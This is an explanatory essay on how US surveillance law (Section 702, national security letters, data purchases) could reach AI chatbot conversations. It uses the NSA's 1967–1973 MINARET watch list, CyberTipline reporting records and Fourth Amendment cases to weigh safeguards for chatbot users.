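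Chat logs would fit into this system differently from email, because a conversation with a chatbot usually involves only one person, while an email has a correspondent who may be American. If NSA collected the Cairo professor's chats, it would see his colleague's words only where he had pasted in her emails, perhaps to ask how to reply. Her own chats would not be in the store unless officials had mistaken her for a foreigner abroad. The government would need an individual order or a warrant to collect them deliberately.

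Section 702 is therefore probably a smaller threat to Americans' chats than to their email. The threat is direct for users outside the United States, because the government can target their accounts and read what they typed.

### Whether the law reaches AI providers

A directive can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". The definition already covered communications and remote computing companies, the two kinds that the Stored Communications Act regulates. In 2024 Congress added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store electronic communications, but exempted those that serve mainly as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

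Read literally, this covers a company that runs a chatbot. An AI provider could still argue, as it could under the Stored Communications Act, that a question typed to a machine is not a communication. The argument is weaker here because the equipment only has to be capable of carrying or storing communications, and a chatbot's servers generally are.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept that FISA applies to them, since both tell users that the government can use it to request the content of their conversations. This does not prove that either company has received a Section 702 directive, because the statement would also be true if the government could use only individual FISA orders. No public court ruling settles whether Section 702 covers AI providers. It probably does, but the text of the definition supports this more strongly than anything known about how the definition has been used.

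### The law expires, and collection continues

In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026, Republican leaders in the House failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Congress instead extended the law to 30 April. The day before that deadline, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher criminal penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The two chambers could agree only on another six-week extension, which the House passed 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

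Section 702 expired on 12 June. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) linked the collapse of Democratic support for renewal to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily.

The expiry did not stop the collection. The court had approved new certifications on 17 March, and under the law's transition rule these remain valid until March 2027. Providers still have to comply until then. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, compared the situation to one in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey a directive because the law behind it had lapsed, and the court ordered Yahoo to comply.

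It was less clear whether agencies could add targets after the law expired, a question Defense One (2026) raised in June. The answer could matter for AI providers in particular, because the transition rule preserves directives already issued, and a company that received its first one after 12 June might have grounds to challenge it. Outsiders could not easily find the answer because the court's March order was still secret in early December. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner had asked the government in April to publish the order within 15 days.

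In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes over in January. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, support renewing it before then. Senator Ron Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order for searches of Americans' private messages. The outcome was undecided as of 18 November.

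The government's best-known argument for Section 702 is that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, a figure that Michigan Public (2026) relayed. This is a strong reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on whether to require a warrant for searches for Americans. The requirement would affect only those searches, so analysts could still search the chats of a ChatGPT user in Cairo or Berlin without a warrant.

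If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, starting in March. In June, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### National security letters

The FBI has a simpler way to get account data. A national security letter is a written demand that the bureau issues itself, without a judge, for records relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. It can reach:

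- the names and service records of telephone and internet customers, and records of whom they contacted and when
- bank records
- credit reports and related information.

Agencies can't use a national security letter to obtain the content of messages. One letter that Twitter received in 2015 asked for a user's name, address, length of service and transactional records, according to BetaNews' *Twitter reveals the worrying content of two secret National Security Letters*. A similar letter to an AI provider could establish who owned an account and perhaps when that person used it, but not what they asked.

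A chatbot company might be able to object that the FBI has no power to send it a letter. The provision on internet companies applies to electronic communication services, and a court might decide that a chatbot company is only a remote computing service.

The same provision forbids the FBI to use a letter in an investigation of an American based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest. As written, this would have protected many of the activists on the watch list, but the word "solely" permits an investigation that has another reason as well. J. Edgar Hoover had argued that foreigners were giving "extremists" money and propaganda, and an agent who made that claim about a protester today would be offering such a reason.

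National security letters are much more common than individual FISA orders. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 a year from 2023 to 2025, each containing about three requests for information on average. Checking such figures takes a lot of work. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found that the government had repeatedly changed the format of its data and published it as scanned documents, and that some of the numbers were inconsistent.

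### What companies may publish

National security letters and FISA orders and directives usually come with an order not to tell anyone about them. A company under such an order can publish only a rough count, in one of four formats allowed by section 1874 of title 50, which FindLaw reproduces. Two of the formats count letters and FISA orders separately, in bands of 500 or 1,000. The other two give a combined total, either in bands of 250 twice a year or in bands of 100 once a year if the figures are at least a year old.

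OpenAI chose the bands of 250 and Anthropic chose the bands of 100. The table compares their figures with those of Google and Automattic, which runs WordPress.com.

| Company and period | Demands | Accounts | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 0–249 | 0–249 | Letters and FISA requests |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0–99 | 0–99 | Letters and FISA requests |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 0–99 | 0–99 | Letters and FISA requests |
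| Google, July to December 2023 | 0–499 | 31,500–31,999 | FISA requests for data other than content |
| Automattic, July to December 2019 | 1–249 | 1–249 | Letters and FISA orders |

OpenAI received between 0 and 249 secret demands in the second half of 2025. The top of that range is about four-fifths of the 309 ordinary and emergency requests it counted exactly for the same months. The range combines demands for names with demands for whole conversations, so a reader can't tell which the government wanted.

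The upper limits still show that, if the reports are accurate, the government was not using these powers to collect the chats of thousands of OpenAI's users in those six months. But OpenAI's limit is too high to rule out surveillance on the scale of the watch list. At 249 accounts every six months, the government could reach almost 3,000 in six years, while the agencies gave NSA about 1,200 American names over a similar period. Anthropic's limit of 99 a year would allow just under 600 in six years. Most of the accounts, if there were any, might well belong to foreigners, but neither company is allowed to say so.

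The number of accounts covered matters more than the number of requests. Google received fewer than 500 requests, but they covered at least 31,500 accounts, an average of more than 60 per request. The figures are for Google as a whole, so the public can't tell from them whether any of the requests concerned Gemini.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish bands that begin at zero, but these are poor evidence that either company has received a secret demand. A cautious company might publish a band from the beginning so that a later switch from "none" to a band would not reveal a demand. The legal argument for reading a band as a hint is still plausible, because the restriction applies only to companies under a secrecy order. Automattic, for example, reported "None" for most periods and "1-249" for just one.

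The figures are also late. Anthropic reports in narrower bands, which require a year's delay, so its report on the second half of 2025 gives national security figures only for 2024. That was still the latest report on Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* in July 2026. OpenAI's headline figures for the first half of 2026 include 28 emergency requests as well as the ordinary ones, but no band for secret demands.

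Companies that use the bands of 500 or 1,000 must also wait 540 days before including the first FISA order they receive for a new product in their figures. The rule does not cover improvements to an existing product, and it is unclear whether a chatbot built into a company's search engine or email service would count as a new product or an improvement.

People whose messages the government has collected rarely learn of it in court either. Prosecutors must notify a defendant before using evidence that comes from Section 702 surveillance, but they gave no such notice in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Agencies may have used the material only for intelligence, or prosecutors may have taken a narrow view of which evidence came from the surveillance, and the published figures are consistent with both explanations.

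### Data the government buys

An agency can buy information that is for sale without a directive or a letter. Data brokers collect and resell personal information, such as the movements of people's phones, and the government is one of their customers. The groups campaigning for a warrant requirement also want Congress to close this "data broker loophole."

The loophole exists partly because the Stored Communications Act generally stops a provider from giving account data to the government without legal process, but lets it give the data to a private company, which may then sell it to the government. The text of messages is better protected, since a provider may not sell it to anyone without a user's consent. If the Act covers chatbots, an AI provider could not lawfully sell its users' conversations to a broker without their consent.

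Other companies could still sell chats. The maker of a browser extension, for instance, may be able to copy what a user types into ChatGPT, and the Act may not restrict that company in the same way. No agency is publicly known to have bought chat logs. A purchase would not appear in the providers' bands or in ODNI's yearly statistics, because neither covers commercial data. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* would not clearly require a warrant for a purchase, because it concerned records that Google had to hand over, not records the police had bought.

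### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Intelligence agencies can also use AI to search data they have bought or collected, which is separate from obtaining anyone's chats. A provider must obey a valid order for a user's conversations, but it can refuse to sell its software for a purpose it objects to. Anthropic tried to do this in early 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon, which includes NSA and which the administration calls the Department of War.

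Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and neither side gave way. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that its products were a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

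Anthropic challenged the decision in court, calling it retaliation that violated its constitutional rights. By June the dispute showed signs of easing in parts of the government, according to *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, a Reuters report carried by Arab News.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point. Its officials answer to Congress and the courts, and it is odd for a supplier to decide which lawful operations a government may carry out. But "lawful" is a weak limit here, because agencies can buy records about huge numbers of Americans without a warrant, and software that can analyze text could combine those records into detailed accounts of people's lives. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's ban in the contract, but its refusal does not show that it was planning to compile such accounts.

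OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three restrictions in the contract: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. The surveillance restriction sounds much like what Anthropic had asked for. The two companies' terms may have differed in definitions or in who would enforce them, but the announcement does not explain either point. OpenAI also says that democratic institutions, rather than companies, should settle many of these questions. In August the company announced a project to help oversight bodies examine how governments use AI for national security (OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026)).

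The scope of OpenAI's restriction depends largely on the word "mass". A program that examined the purchased records of every American would surely break the restriction. The watch list might not have broken it, since the list never contained more than several hundred Americans at once. An agency that used AI to search its files for 600 named protesters could argue that its surveillance was targeted.

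## What agencies do with the material they receive

The watch list gave the agencies very little of what they had asked for. General Yarborough wanted to know whether foreign governments were controlling American protest groups. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control, although NSA sent out about 2,000 reports from the civil disturbance list. Most of the messages were personal or concerned publicly known rallies. One sender supported the Vietnam War and was inviting speakers to a rally.

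The true number of reports is probably higher than 2,000. NSA kept these documents for less than five years, so by 1975 it had destroyed the material from 1967 to the autumn of 1969. According to a footnote in the committee's staff report, the 2,000 reports all date from after that. Allen nevertheless presented his totals to the senators as figures for the full six years.

### Whether the reports were useful

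The FBI, which had supplied most of the names, gave two different opinions of the results. In June 1970, J. Edgar Hoover wrote to NSA that the material had been "helpful in determining the extent of international cooperation among New Leftists". Five years later Raymond Wannall, a senior FBI official, told the committee there had been "very little in the way of good product". Neither was a neutral judge, since Hoover was writing to an agency whose help he wanted to keep and Wannall was testifying after the programme had become an embarrassment.

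Allen made the best case for the reports at the public hearing recorded in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*. He said he was not the right person to ask about their value, but he credited the work with preventing a major terrorist act in the United States and stopping some large drug shipments. An earlier version of his evidence had also credited the watch list with preventing the assassination of a prominent American abroad. Allen withdrew that claim because NSA was no longer sure that the watch list had picked out the intercepted message that provided the warning.

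His correction shows how hard it is to measure what the list added. NSA was already intercepting nearly all of this traffic for other reasons, and its analysts might have noticed some of the important messages without searching for an American's name. Allen's two remaining examples may be sound, but he gave no details that would let anyone check them. They also concerned terrorism and drugs, so they do little to justify searching for antiwar activists' messages.

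### Four agencies, four uses

The FBI used the reports for leads. A telegram about a speaking tour, for example, might give agents the name of a host or a donor. From 1956 to 1971 the bureau also ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups with methods such as anonymous letters and false rumours. The committee's staff noted that the two efforts overlapped, but did not connect any intercept with a COINTELPRO operation.

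Senator Mondale raised with Allen the risk that NSA might unknowingly be helping the FBI pursue an illegal aim by gathering information for it. Allen agreed that the law should protect his agency from being drawn into such work.

The CIA kept files on alleged antiwar radicals for its CHAOS programme. In 1975 the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to investigate the CIA, found that CHAOS had compiled files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of some 300,000 people and organisations. The NSA can have supplied only a small part of this material.

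The Defense Intelligence Agency was interested in travel to North Vietnam, and the Secret Service in protecting officials, but NSA did not send its reports only to the agency that had asked for them. When it intercepted a message about someone on the Secret Service's list of activists, it always sent the message to the CIA as well, and often to the FBI. If the Secret Service had listed a man only because he might attend a demonstration, his telegram could still end up with an agency that was compiling files on radicals.

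NSA stopped sending the reports to other agencies in August 1973, after almost six years. Benson Buffham, Allen's deputy, gave the committee three reasons, one of which was that NSA could not be certain what those agencies were doing with the information.

### Reports that left no file

The MINARET charter of July 1969 made that question much harder to answer. An assistant director of NSA issued the charter, which has only three numbered paragraphs. It covered messages about civil disturbances, antiwar demonstrations and military deserters who had joined the antiwar movement. The text in the Church Committee's exhibits told NSA's staff to:

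- classify the reports Top Secret
- stamp them "Background Use Only"
- address them to named people
- identify them by a date and time, without a serial number
- leave out any sign that they came from NSA.

An official who received a watch list report could use it to guide his next steps, but could not cite it in a study or use it in court. Admiral Gayler's memorandum of January 1971 was stricter and ruled out "evidential or other public use under any circumstances".

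The missing serial number mattered because NSA normally numbered and filed every report, so a later reader could find a report or notice that one was gone. Buffham described the MINARET material as "display items, show-to items" and believed that NSA's permanent files contained no record of it. NSA also asked some of the agencies to destroy their copies or return them within two weeks, a request it did not make even for its most sensitive foreign intelligence.

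If a defence lawyer in 1971 had asked whether the government had read his client's telegrams, an FBI clerk might have found nothing, or a page with no source on it. An NSA clerk searching the numbered reports would also have found nothing. Both could honestly have answered no, and an auditor would have had no number to match between the two agencies' files.

The concealment was incomplete. NSA must have kept some copies, since it could later count the reports from after 1969. When Henry Petersen of the Justice Department asked about the defendants in a criminal case in 1973, NSA found that it had intercepted their messages. But Petersen had not previously known that the watch list existed. An outsider could learn about the interceptions only by asking the right question of the few people who knew.

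NSA's main explanation was that it had to protect its sources. If a prosecutor had used a telegram in court, the judge might have demanded to know how the government got it, and foreign governments could then have learned which channels NSA was reading. NSA also wanted to keep the material away from ordinary police work and argued that limiting the number of readers protected the privacy of the Americans concerned.

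These concerns were real, but they do not explain why NSA hid this material more carefully than other secret intercepts, whose sources needed just as much protection. The committee concluded that NSA was also hiding its part in work beyond its normal mission. When Senator Schweiker asked, Allen said it was possible that doubts about legality had played a role.

Allen thought the restrictions had made the intelligence significantly less valuable. Under the restrictions, nobody could be convicted on the evidence of an intercepted telegram, but this also kept the telegrams out of trials, where a defendant was most likely to learn about the interception and challenge it.

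### What happens to a chat after disclosure

Police today can use a disclosed chat openly, and sometimes do immediately. In the Florida case, the sheriff's office quoted the woman's diary-like messages to Claude in an arrest report, and news outlets repeated them within weeks. This gave her lawyer something to contest, which the people on the watch list never had, but it also made the messages public before any court had decided whether she had committed a crime.

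Disclosed chats also move between agencies. When OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had written about killing his ex-girlfriend, the case went to detectives in Florida, who were better placed to protect her. Anthropic's reports to the San Francisco police later reached a newspaper.

Very little else is known about what agencies do with the chat logs they receive. No American agency appears to have published rules specifically for chat logs, so a user cannot look up how long the FBI or a county sheriff will keep one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their rules for disclosing a conversation, but they lose control of it once an agency has a copy. The publishers in the Times case received chats without names, under written limits on copying. A referral, by contrast, has to identify the user to be useful, and usually no judge has set limits on it.

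The Stored Communications Act mostly covers how the government gets messages. It also forbids officials to improperly disclose records obtained by warrant, court order or subpoena, but that provision does not mention records a provider has volunteered in an emergency. The federal wiretap law is much stricter about how material is handled after it is collected. Police who tap a telephone must give the recordings to a judge to seal, and the judge must normally have the people named in the order notified within 90 days after the order ends.

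California has the clearest rule on keeping volunteered messages. Under its Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which took effect in 2016, a state or local agency that receives messages voluntarily from a provider must destroy them within 90 days. It can keep them longer with the consent of the sender or recipient, with a court order, or in a database used to investigate child abuse images. An agency that obtains someone's data in an emergency must explain why to a court within three court days, and the judge must order the data destroyed if there was no emergency.

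The law gives somebody outside the agency a reason to look at the material and a deadline for doing so, which is close to what the watch list lacked. But it does not bind the FBI or police in other states. The 90-day rule also covers messages but not basic account data, so it may not require the removal of a name and telephone number, the kind of details Anthropic gave the San Francisco police.

Agencies that obtain chats with a warrant can end up with much more than they were looking for. Federal rules let investigators copy a large body of electronic data and search it for the relevant items later. In *United States v. Ganias*, Army investigators copied an accountant's computers in 2003 while looking into two of his clients. The government kept the irrelevant files for more than two years, then obtained a new warrant and searched them for evidence that the accountant had evaded his own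 taxes. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2014 that this violated the Fourth Amendment. The full court upheld his conviction in 2016 because the agents had acted in good faith, but did not decide whether keeping the files had been lawful.

Investigators would be at least as tempted to keep a person's AI chats as an accountant's files. If police obtained a year of chats to investigate a fraud, they would probably also have the person's remarks about drugs, marriage and politics.

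An agency can also use a chat as a lead without mentioning it, as the FBI did with the NSA's reports. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was passing tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps and informants to agents around the country. The agents had instructions to leave the unit out of their reports and to recreate the investigation from another starting point, a practice called parallel construction. They might be told to watch for a certain lorry, for example, which local police would then stop for a traffic offence. No agency is known to have done this with a chat log, but if one did, neither the defendant nor the provider would be likely to find out.

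### Whether a wrongly reported person can find out

Suppose a provider mistakes a screenwriter's dialogue for a threat and reports her to the police in Ohio. An officer reads the passage, recognises it as fiction and closes the case. The screenwriter is not charged, so no prosecutor has to show her the evidence. Federal law does not require the provider or the police to tell her about the report. The police may still have her name and address on file beside the word "threat", and an officer called to her home a year later might see that entry without learning that the passage was fiction.

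She could ask the police for the record, but state public records laws usually let agencies withhold some investigative material. She would also have to suspect that the record existed. Laws on clearing criminal records would probably not help much either, since most of them cover arrests and convictions, not tips that led to no arrest.

Federal rules require some shared police databases to delete old information. A federally funded criminal intelligence system may include a person only on reasonable suspicion of involvement in a crime, and must remove the entry after five years unless somebody confirms that it is still valid. The rules also forbid entries about political or religious views that do not directly relate to criminal activity. But the Justice Department's guidance treats unverified tips separately, so an agency could keep a provider's report in another system that the five-year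 limit does not cover.

If the FBI has the report, the Privacy Act of 1974 may offer more help. Congress passed it just before the Church Committee began work. It lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct many of the records federal agencies hold about them, and it restricts the records agencies can keep of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. However, it also lets law enforcement agencies exempt many files from access and correction, and the FBI has done so.

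Eric Garris, who ran the website Antiwar.com, got an FBI record deleted. An agent had written a memorandum about Antiwar.com in 2004, after the site posted a copy of an FBI list of terrorism suspects. The bureau decided not to investigate further but kept the memorandum. Garris learned of it in 2011 and sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete it, reasoning that an agency may keep a record of protected speech only while it is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity.

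The federal appeals court in Washington had ruled differently in 1996, holding that a record only had to be relevant when the agency collected it. Even with a ruling in his favour, Garris, a journalist with lawyers, took eight years to get one memorandum removed. Someone whose angry message to a chatbot had worried a reviewer would also find it harder to show that the record was unrelated to law enforcement.

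### The record of the CyberTipline

The best evidence about companies' reports to the authorities comes from reports of child sexual abuse material, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has collected through its CyberTipline since 1998. The centre estimates where the user lives and passes the report to police there, most often outside the United States.

The centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral image. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents. Although many of these reports have led the police to children in serious danger, and nobody has proposed a better source of such information, no police force could investigate them all.

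Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues at Stanford interviewed police officers and staff at the centre and at technology companies for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). They found that officers often cannot tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports may each describe a man who uploaded one illegal image, but only one of them leads police to a man who is abusing a child. Some companies leave out details that would help the police choose, and some report images shared as a joke or out of outrage. The paper repeats an estimate that only 5 to 8 per cent of reports lead to an arrest.

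The law gives companies a reason to report when in doubt. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence, while one that reports too much is largely immune from lawsuits. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could similarly lead AI providers to report possible threats of violence when in doubt.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from the American centre in 2024 and judged about 106,400 of them relevant to a crime under German law. The other 48 per cent were not necessarily false accusations, since an image may be illegal in one country and legal in another.

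The Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2022). The police confirmed that 852 involved child abuse material and found that at least 471 did not. The council complained that the police kept the personal data of people they had cleared. European data protection law, which applies in Ireland, generally gives people stronger rights to have police records erased than American law does, but those rights are of limited use to someone who doesn't know he was reported.

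One mistaken report can lead police to collect a wide range of a person's private data. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes a San Francisco father who photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged a photograph, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police then used a warrant to get his searches, location history, messages, photographs and documents from Google. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred.

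Mark learned of the investigation only when the police wrote to him that December. The investigator had tried to reach him earlier but could not, because Mark had lost his email address and phone number along with his Google account. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him. Its reviewers had looked at the pictures of the child before reporting Mark, but this did not prevent the mistake because they could not see the nurse's request.

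Police receive far fewer referrals of violent chats, so they can probably still look at each one. But if German police set aside nearly half of the reports about images, a fairly high share of false alarms among reported threats would not be surprising. No police force has published that share.

### When a company's search counts as the government's

Most of the law on whether police may open what a company sends them also comes from cases involving the CyberTipline. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can usually search its own service and report what it finds. Without a warrant, police may then look at the same material, because the company's search has already exposed it, but they may not go further. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this rule, called the private search doctrine, in a 1984 case about a damaged parcel that delivery company employees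 had opened.

The rule is difficult to apply when only software has scanned a file. A hash match can identify a known illegal image without any employee seeing it. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an officer who then opens the file learns anything new.

| Case | What the company's software had matched | Who opened files without a warrant | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman*, 2016 | One of four images attached to an AOL email | The centre, which opened the email and all four | The centre counts as part of the government or its agent, and it went beyond AOL's search. |
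| *Reddick*, 2018 | Files on a Microsoft service | A detective | Lawful. He only confirmed what the match had shown. |
| *Miller*, 2020 | Two files in a Gmail account | A detective | Lawful, for similar reasons. |
| *Wilson*, 2021 | Four images attached to a Gmail message | A federal agent and a detective | Unlawful. Nobody at Google had looked at the images. |
| *Maher*, 2024 | One image in a Google account | The police | The police needed a warrant, but the court admitted the evidence because they had acted in good faith. |

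Companies do not always tell the centre whether an employee has viewed a file. When they don't, the centre's staff and the police may need a warrant to open it because of *Wilson*. The Stanford researchers found that this slowed the sorting of reports.

When a provider reports a chat, police can therefore probably read a threat without a warrant if a human reviewer has already read it. If the reviewer read ten messages and the provider sent three hundred, the other 290 would resemble the three images in *Ackerman* that AOL's software had not matched. Police could still argue that an emergency left no time for a warrant, but that argument would be weaker for messages unrelated to the threat.

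Courts have mostly declined to treat the companies as agents of the state. Judges ask whether the government knew of and encouraged a search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it. In *Miller*, the court accepted that Google scanned for abuse images to protect its business. Congress has also left such scanning voluntary, but a voluntary search can still count as the government's. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require, because the government had clearly encouraged them.

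If the FBI gave OpenAI a list of activists and asked it to search their chats, the company would very likely be acting for the government, and the search would generally need a warrant. This protects people much better than the law did in 1967, but only if somebody finds out about the request. The same rule makes it risky for an agency to help a provider design its scanning, even to reduce the number of innocent people reported. According to the Stanford researchers, the centre already hesitates to tell companies what to look for, in case a court decides that the companies are searching on its behalf.

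## What ended the watch list, and what rules have worked since

The watch list lasted as long as nobody outside the government could find out about it. In 1973 several defendants in a criminal case came close to discovering it, and within months NSA had stopped searching for Americans by name. Congress later passed a statute and set up a special court and permanent oversight committees. Their record is mixed, but it gives some idea of which rules would protect chatbot users.

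### From the *Keith* decision to the last report

On 19 June 1972 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. It involved warrantless wiretaps and three Americans charged with conspiring to destroy government property. There was no evidence that foreigners had taken part. Judge Keith read the wiretap logs in private, ruled the surveillance unlawful and ordered the government to disclose the conversations. The Supreme Court agreed that the President could not order warrantless surveillance of domestic organisations, even to protect the country from subversion. It did not decide what the President could do about foreign powers and their agents.

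The ruling concerned wiretaps, but the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976) explains why it also threatened the watch list. NSA was searching without warrants for members of domestic groups. Those searches also looked unlawful unless a group was acting with a foreign power, and NSA had found very little sign of foreign control. NSA nevertheless continued the searches for more than a year.

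*Keith* also meant that if a defendant asked about surveillance, a judge could make the government choose between revealing it and dropping the charges. The government faced that choice in 1973. The committee did not name the case, but it was almost certainly the Detroit prosecution of members of the Weather Underground, a group that had bombed government buildings. Damon Keith was again the judge. In mid-1971, the Secret Service and the FBI had put a group that included some of the defendants on the watch list, and NSA had sent both agencies some of the defendants' international messages.

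NSA and the Justice Department discussed the watch list in July and August. Lew Allen became NSA's director on 15 August, and by the end of the month NSA had stopped sending the reports. On 28 August, NSA officials told Assistant Attorney General Henry Petersen that they had intercepted the defendants' messages and that they opposed any disclosure of "this technique and program".

On 7 September Petersen gave the FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, three days to describe the bureau's requests to NSA and how *Keith* affected them. Kelley replied that the FBI wanted information on people "known to be involved in illegal and violent activities". He argued that *Keith* did not apply, partly because NSA did not know in advance whose messages it would pick up. The committee found this argument difficult to defend, since the FBI had given NSA the names.

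On 17 September Allen asked the head of each agency to review its list and confirm that the contents were appropriate. He mentioned growing "pressures for disclosure of sources by the Congress, the courts, and the press". Agencies had reviewed their lists before, but Allen told the Church Committee that this time he had also wanted them to review their legal authority.

On 1 October, before the results were in, Attorney General Elliot Richardson wrote to Allen that *Keith* made the watch list legally questionable, and asked him to immediately stop sending information from it to the FBI and the Secret Service. He also told those two agencies to stop asking for it and to get his approval before making any new request. Allen agreed on 4 October, and NSA formally ended the watch-list work on Americans that autumn. The government dropped the criminal case, so no court ever ruled on the list.

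### Why it ended in 1973

Fear of disclosure in court was probably the main reason the watch list ended. Allen's deputy gave it as one of NSA's reasons for stopping the reports, along with wanting to be certain that NSA was acting lawfully. A new director and the recent closure of the drug list also made it easier to stop. But NSA's managers had reviewed the work for six years without ending it, and senior officials who knew of it had let it continue.

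NSA had already suspended the reports before Allen's letter, so the letter alone did not stop them. Petersen's demand for justification was more effective. He made the FBI justify the practice in writing in light of a particular Supreme Court decision, and found its answer so weak that on 21 September he advised Richardson to end the requests. Earlier reviewers had mostly asked whether the names came through the proper channels.

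The ending was fragile, however. Richardson resigned on 20 October, less than three weeks after his letter, when President Nixon ordered him to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. His letter also still allowed NSA to pass on relevant information that it acquired in the routine collection of foreign intelligence, and Allen relied on this exception in his reply. He maintained that NSA had collected the listed Americans' messages only as "an incidental and unintended act" while intercepting foreign communications. Even if the collection was incidental, NSA deliberately searched it for 600 American names.

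The committee warned that no statute expressly forbade the watch list, so NSA could start it again whenever the executive branch ordered it to.

In October 1974, James Bamford, then a Navy reservist, spent two weeks at a listening post in Puerto Rico, where an operator let him hear Americans talking on a channel the station was targeting. In The Intercept's *The NSA and Me* (2014), he recalled telling the committee about it in July 1975, after learning that the NSA claimed to have closed its questionable operations. He wrote that the committee's staff inspected the station and found the eavesdropping still going on.

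In the committee's less damning published account, NSA said it kept monitoring the South American telephone links for foreign intelligence and stopped in July 1975 because the results were poor. Both accounts could be true, since NSA could remove every American name from its lists and still overhear many Americans.

### Why nobody went to prison

After the Rockefeller Commission reported in June 1975, the Justice Department set up a task force to consider prosecutions. The task force got limited cooperation from NSA. A task force lawyer complained that investigators "had to ask the right question to elicit the right answer or document".

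The Intercept's *Department of Justice Prosecutive Summary into NSA and CIA Criminal Activities* (2014) reproduces a draft summary of the task force's conclusions, dated 4 March 1977. The task force had found 23 kinds of questionable surveillance and thought only eight, including MINARET, deserved further discussion. Bamford quotes a fuller report in which the task force found that MINARET raised "prima facie questions of criminality", meaning that it looked at first examination like a possible crime. He describes the operations that remained after the first review as fair game for prosecution. But the draft summary recommends against prosecuting anyone for MINARET and proposes ending the whole inquiry.

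The task force expected the defendants to have several good arguments:

- In 1971 the Attorney General had decided that the President could order electronic surveillance to learn about possible domestic violence. *Keith* came a year later.
- In 1975 another Attorney General had told the Senate that people who sent messages by radio arguably had no reason to expect privacy.
- A Top Secret order suggested that the usual restrictions on intelligence agencies did not apply to NSA.
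- The Church Committee itself had found no statute that controlled NSA's interception work or prohibited the watch list.

The committee had stressed the lack of a law in order to persuade Congress to pass one, but the same finding would have helped NSA's officials in court.

The task force also thought that prosecution would be unfair. It had found no one who had used the surveillance for personal or partisan purposes, and it blamed "a 35-year failing of Presidents and the Congress". It expected defendants to pass the blame upwards, and finally "from the living to the dead". A trial would also have exposed secret documents and methods. The surviving copy of the draft does not record whether the head of the Criminal Division accepted its recommendations, but the government never prosecuted anyone over the watch list. MuckRock's *The Justice Department refused to prosecute CIA for illegal surveillance*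 describes similar decisions in 1976 and 1977 about the CIA's surveillance and opening of mail.

Adele Halkin and other opponents of the Vietnam War had no more success when they sued over NSA's interception of their messages. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that even confirming whether NSA had intercepted a particular person's messages would reveal a state secret. The risk of disclosure thus protected the people who had run the watch list, though it had earlier helped to end the program.

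### The 1978 Act and the oversight committees

President Ford issued the first new rules in February 1976, in Executive Order 11905. According to *Time of Investigations Part 2*, an NSA history, the order barred the agency from intercepting messages to or from the United States, or targeting Americans abroad, except under lawful procedures approved by the Attorney General. It also ended several kinds of help that NSA was still giving law enforcement more than two years after Richardson's letter. But a later president could have withdrawn the order.

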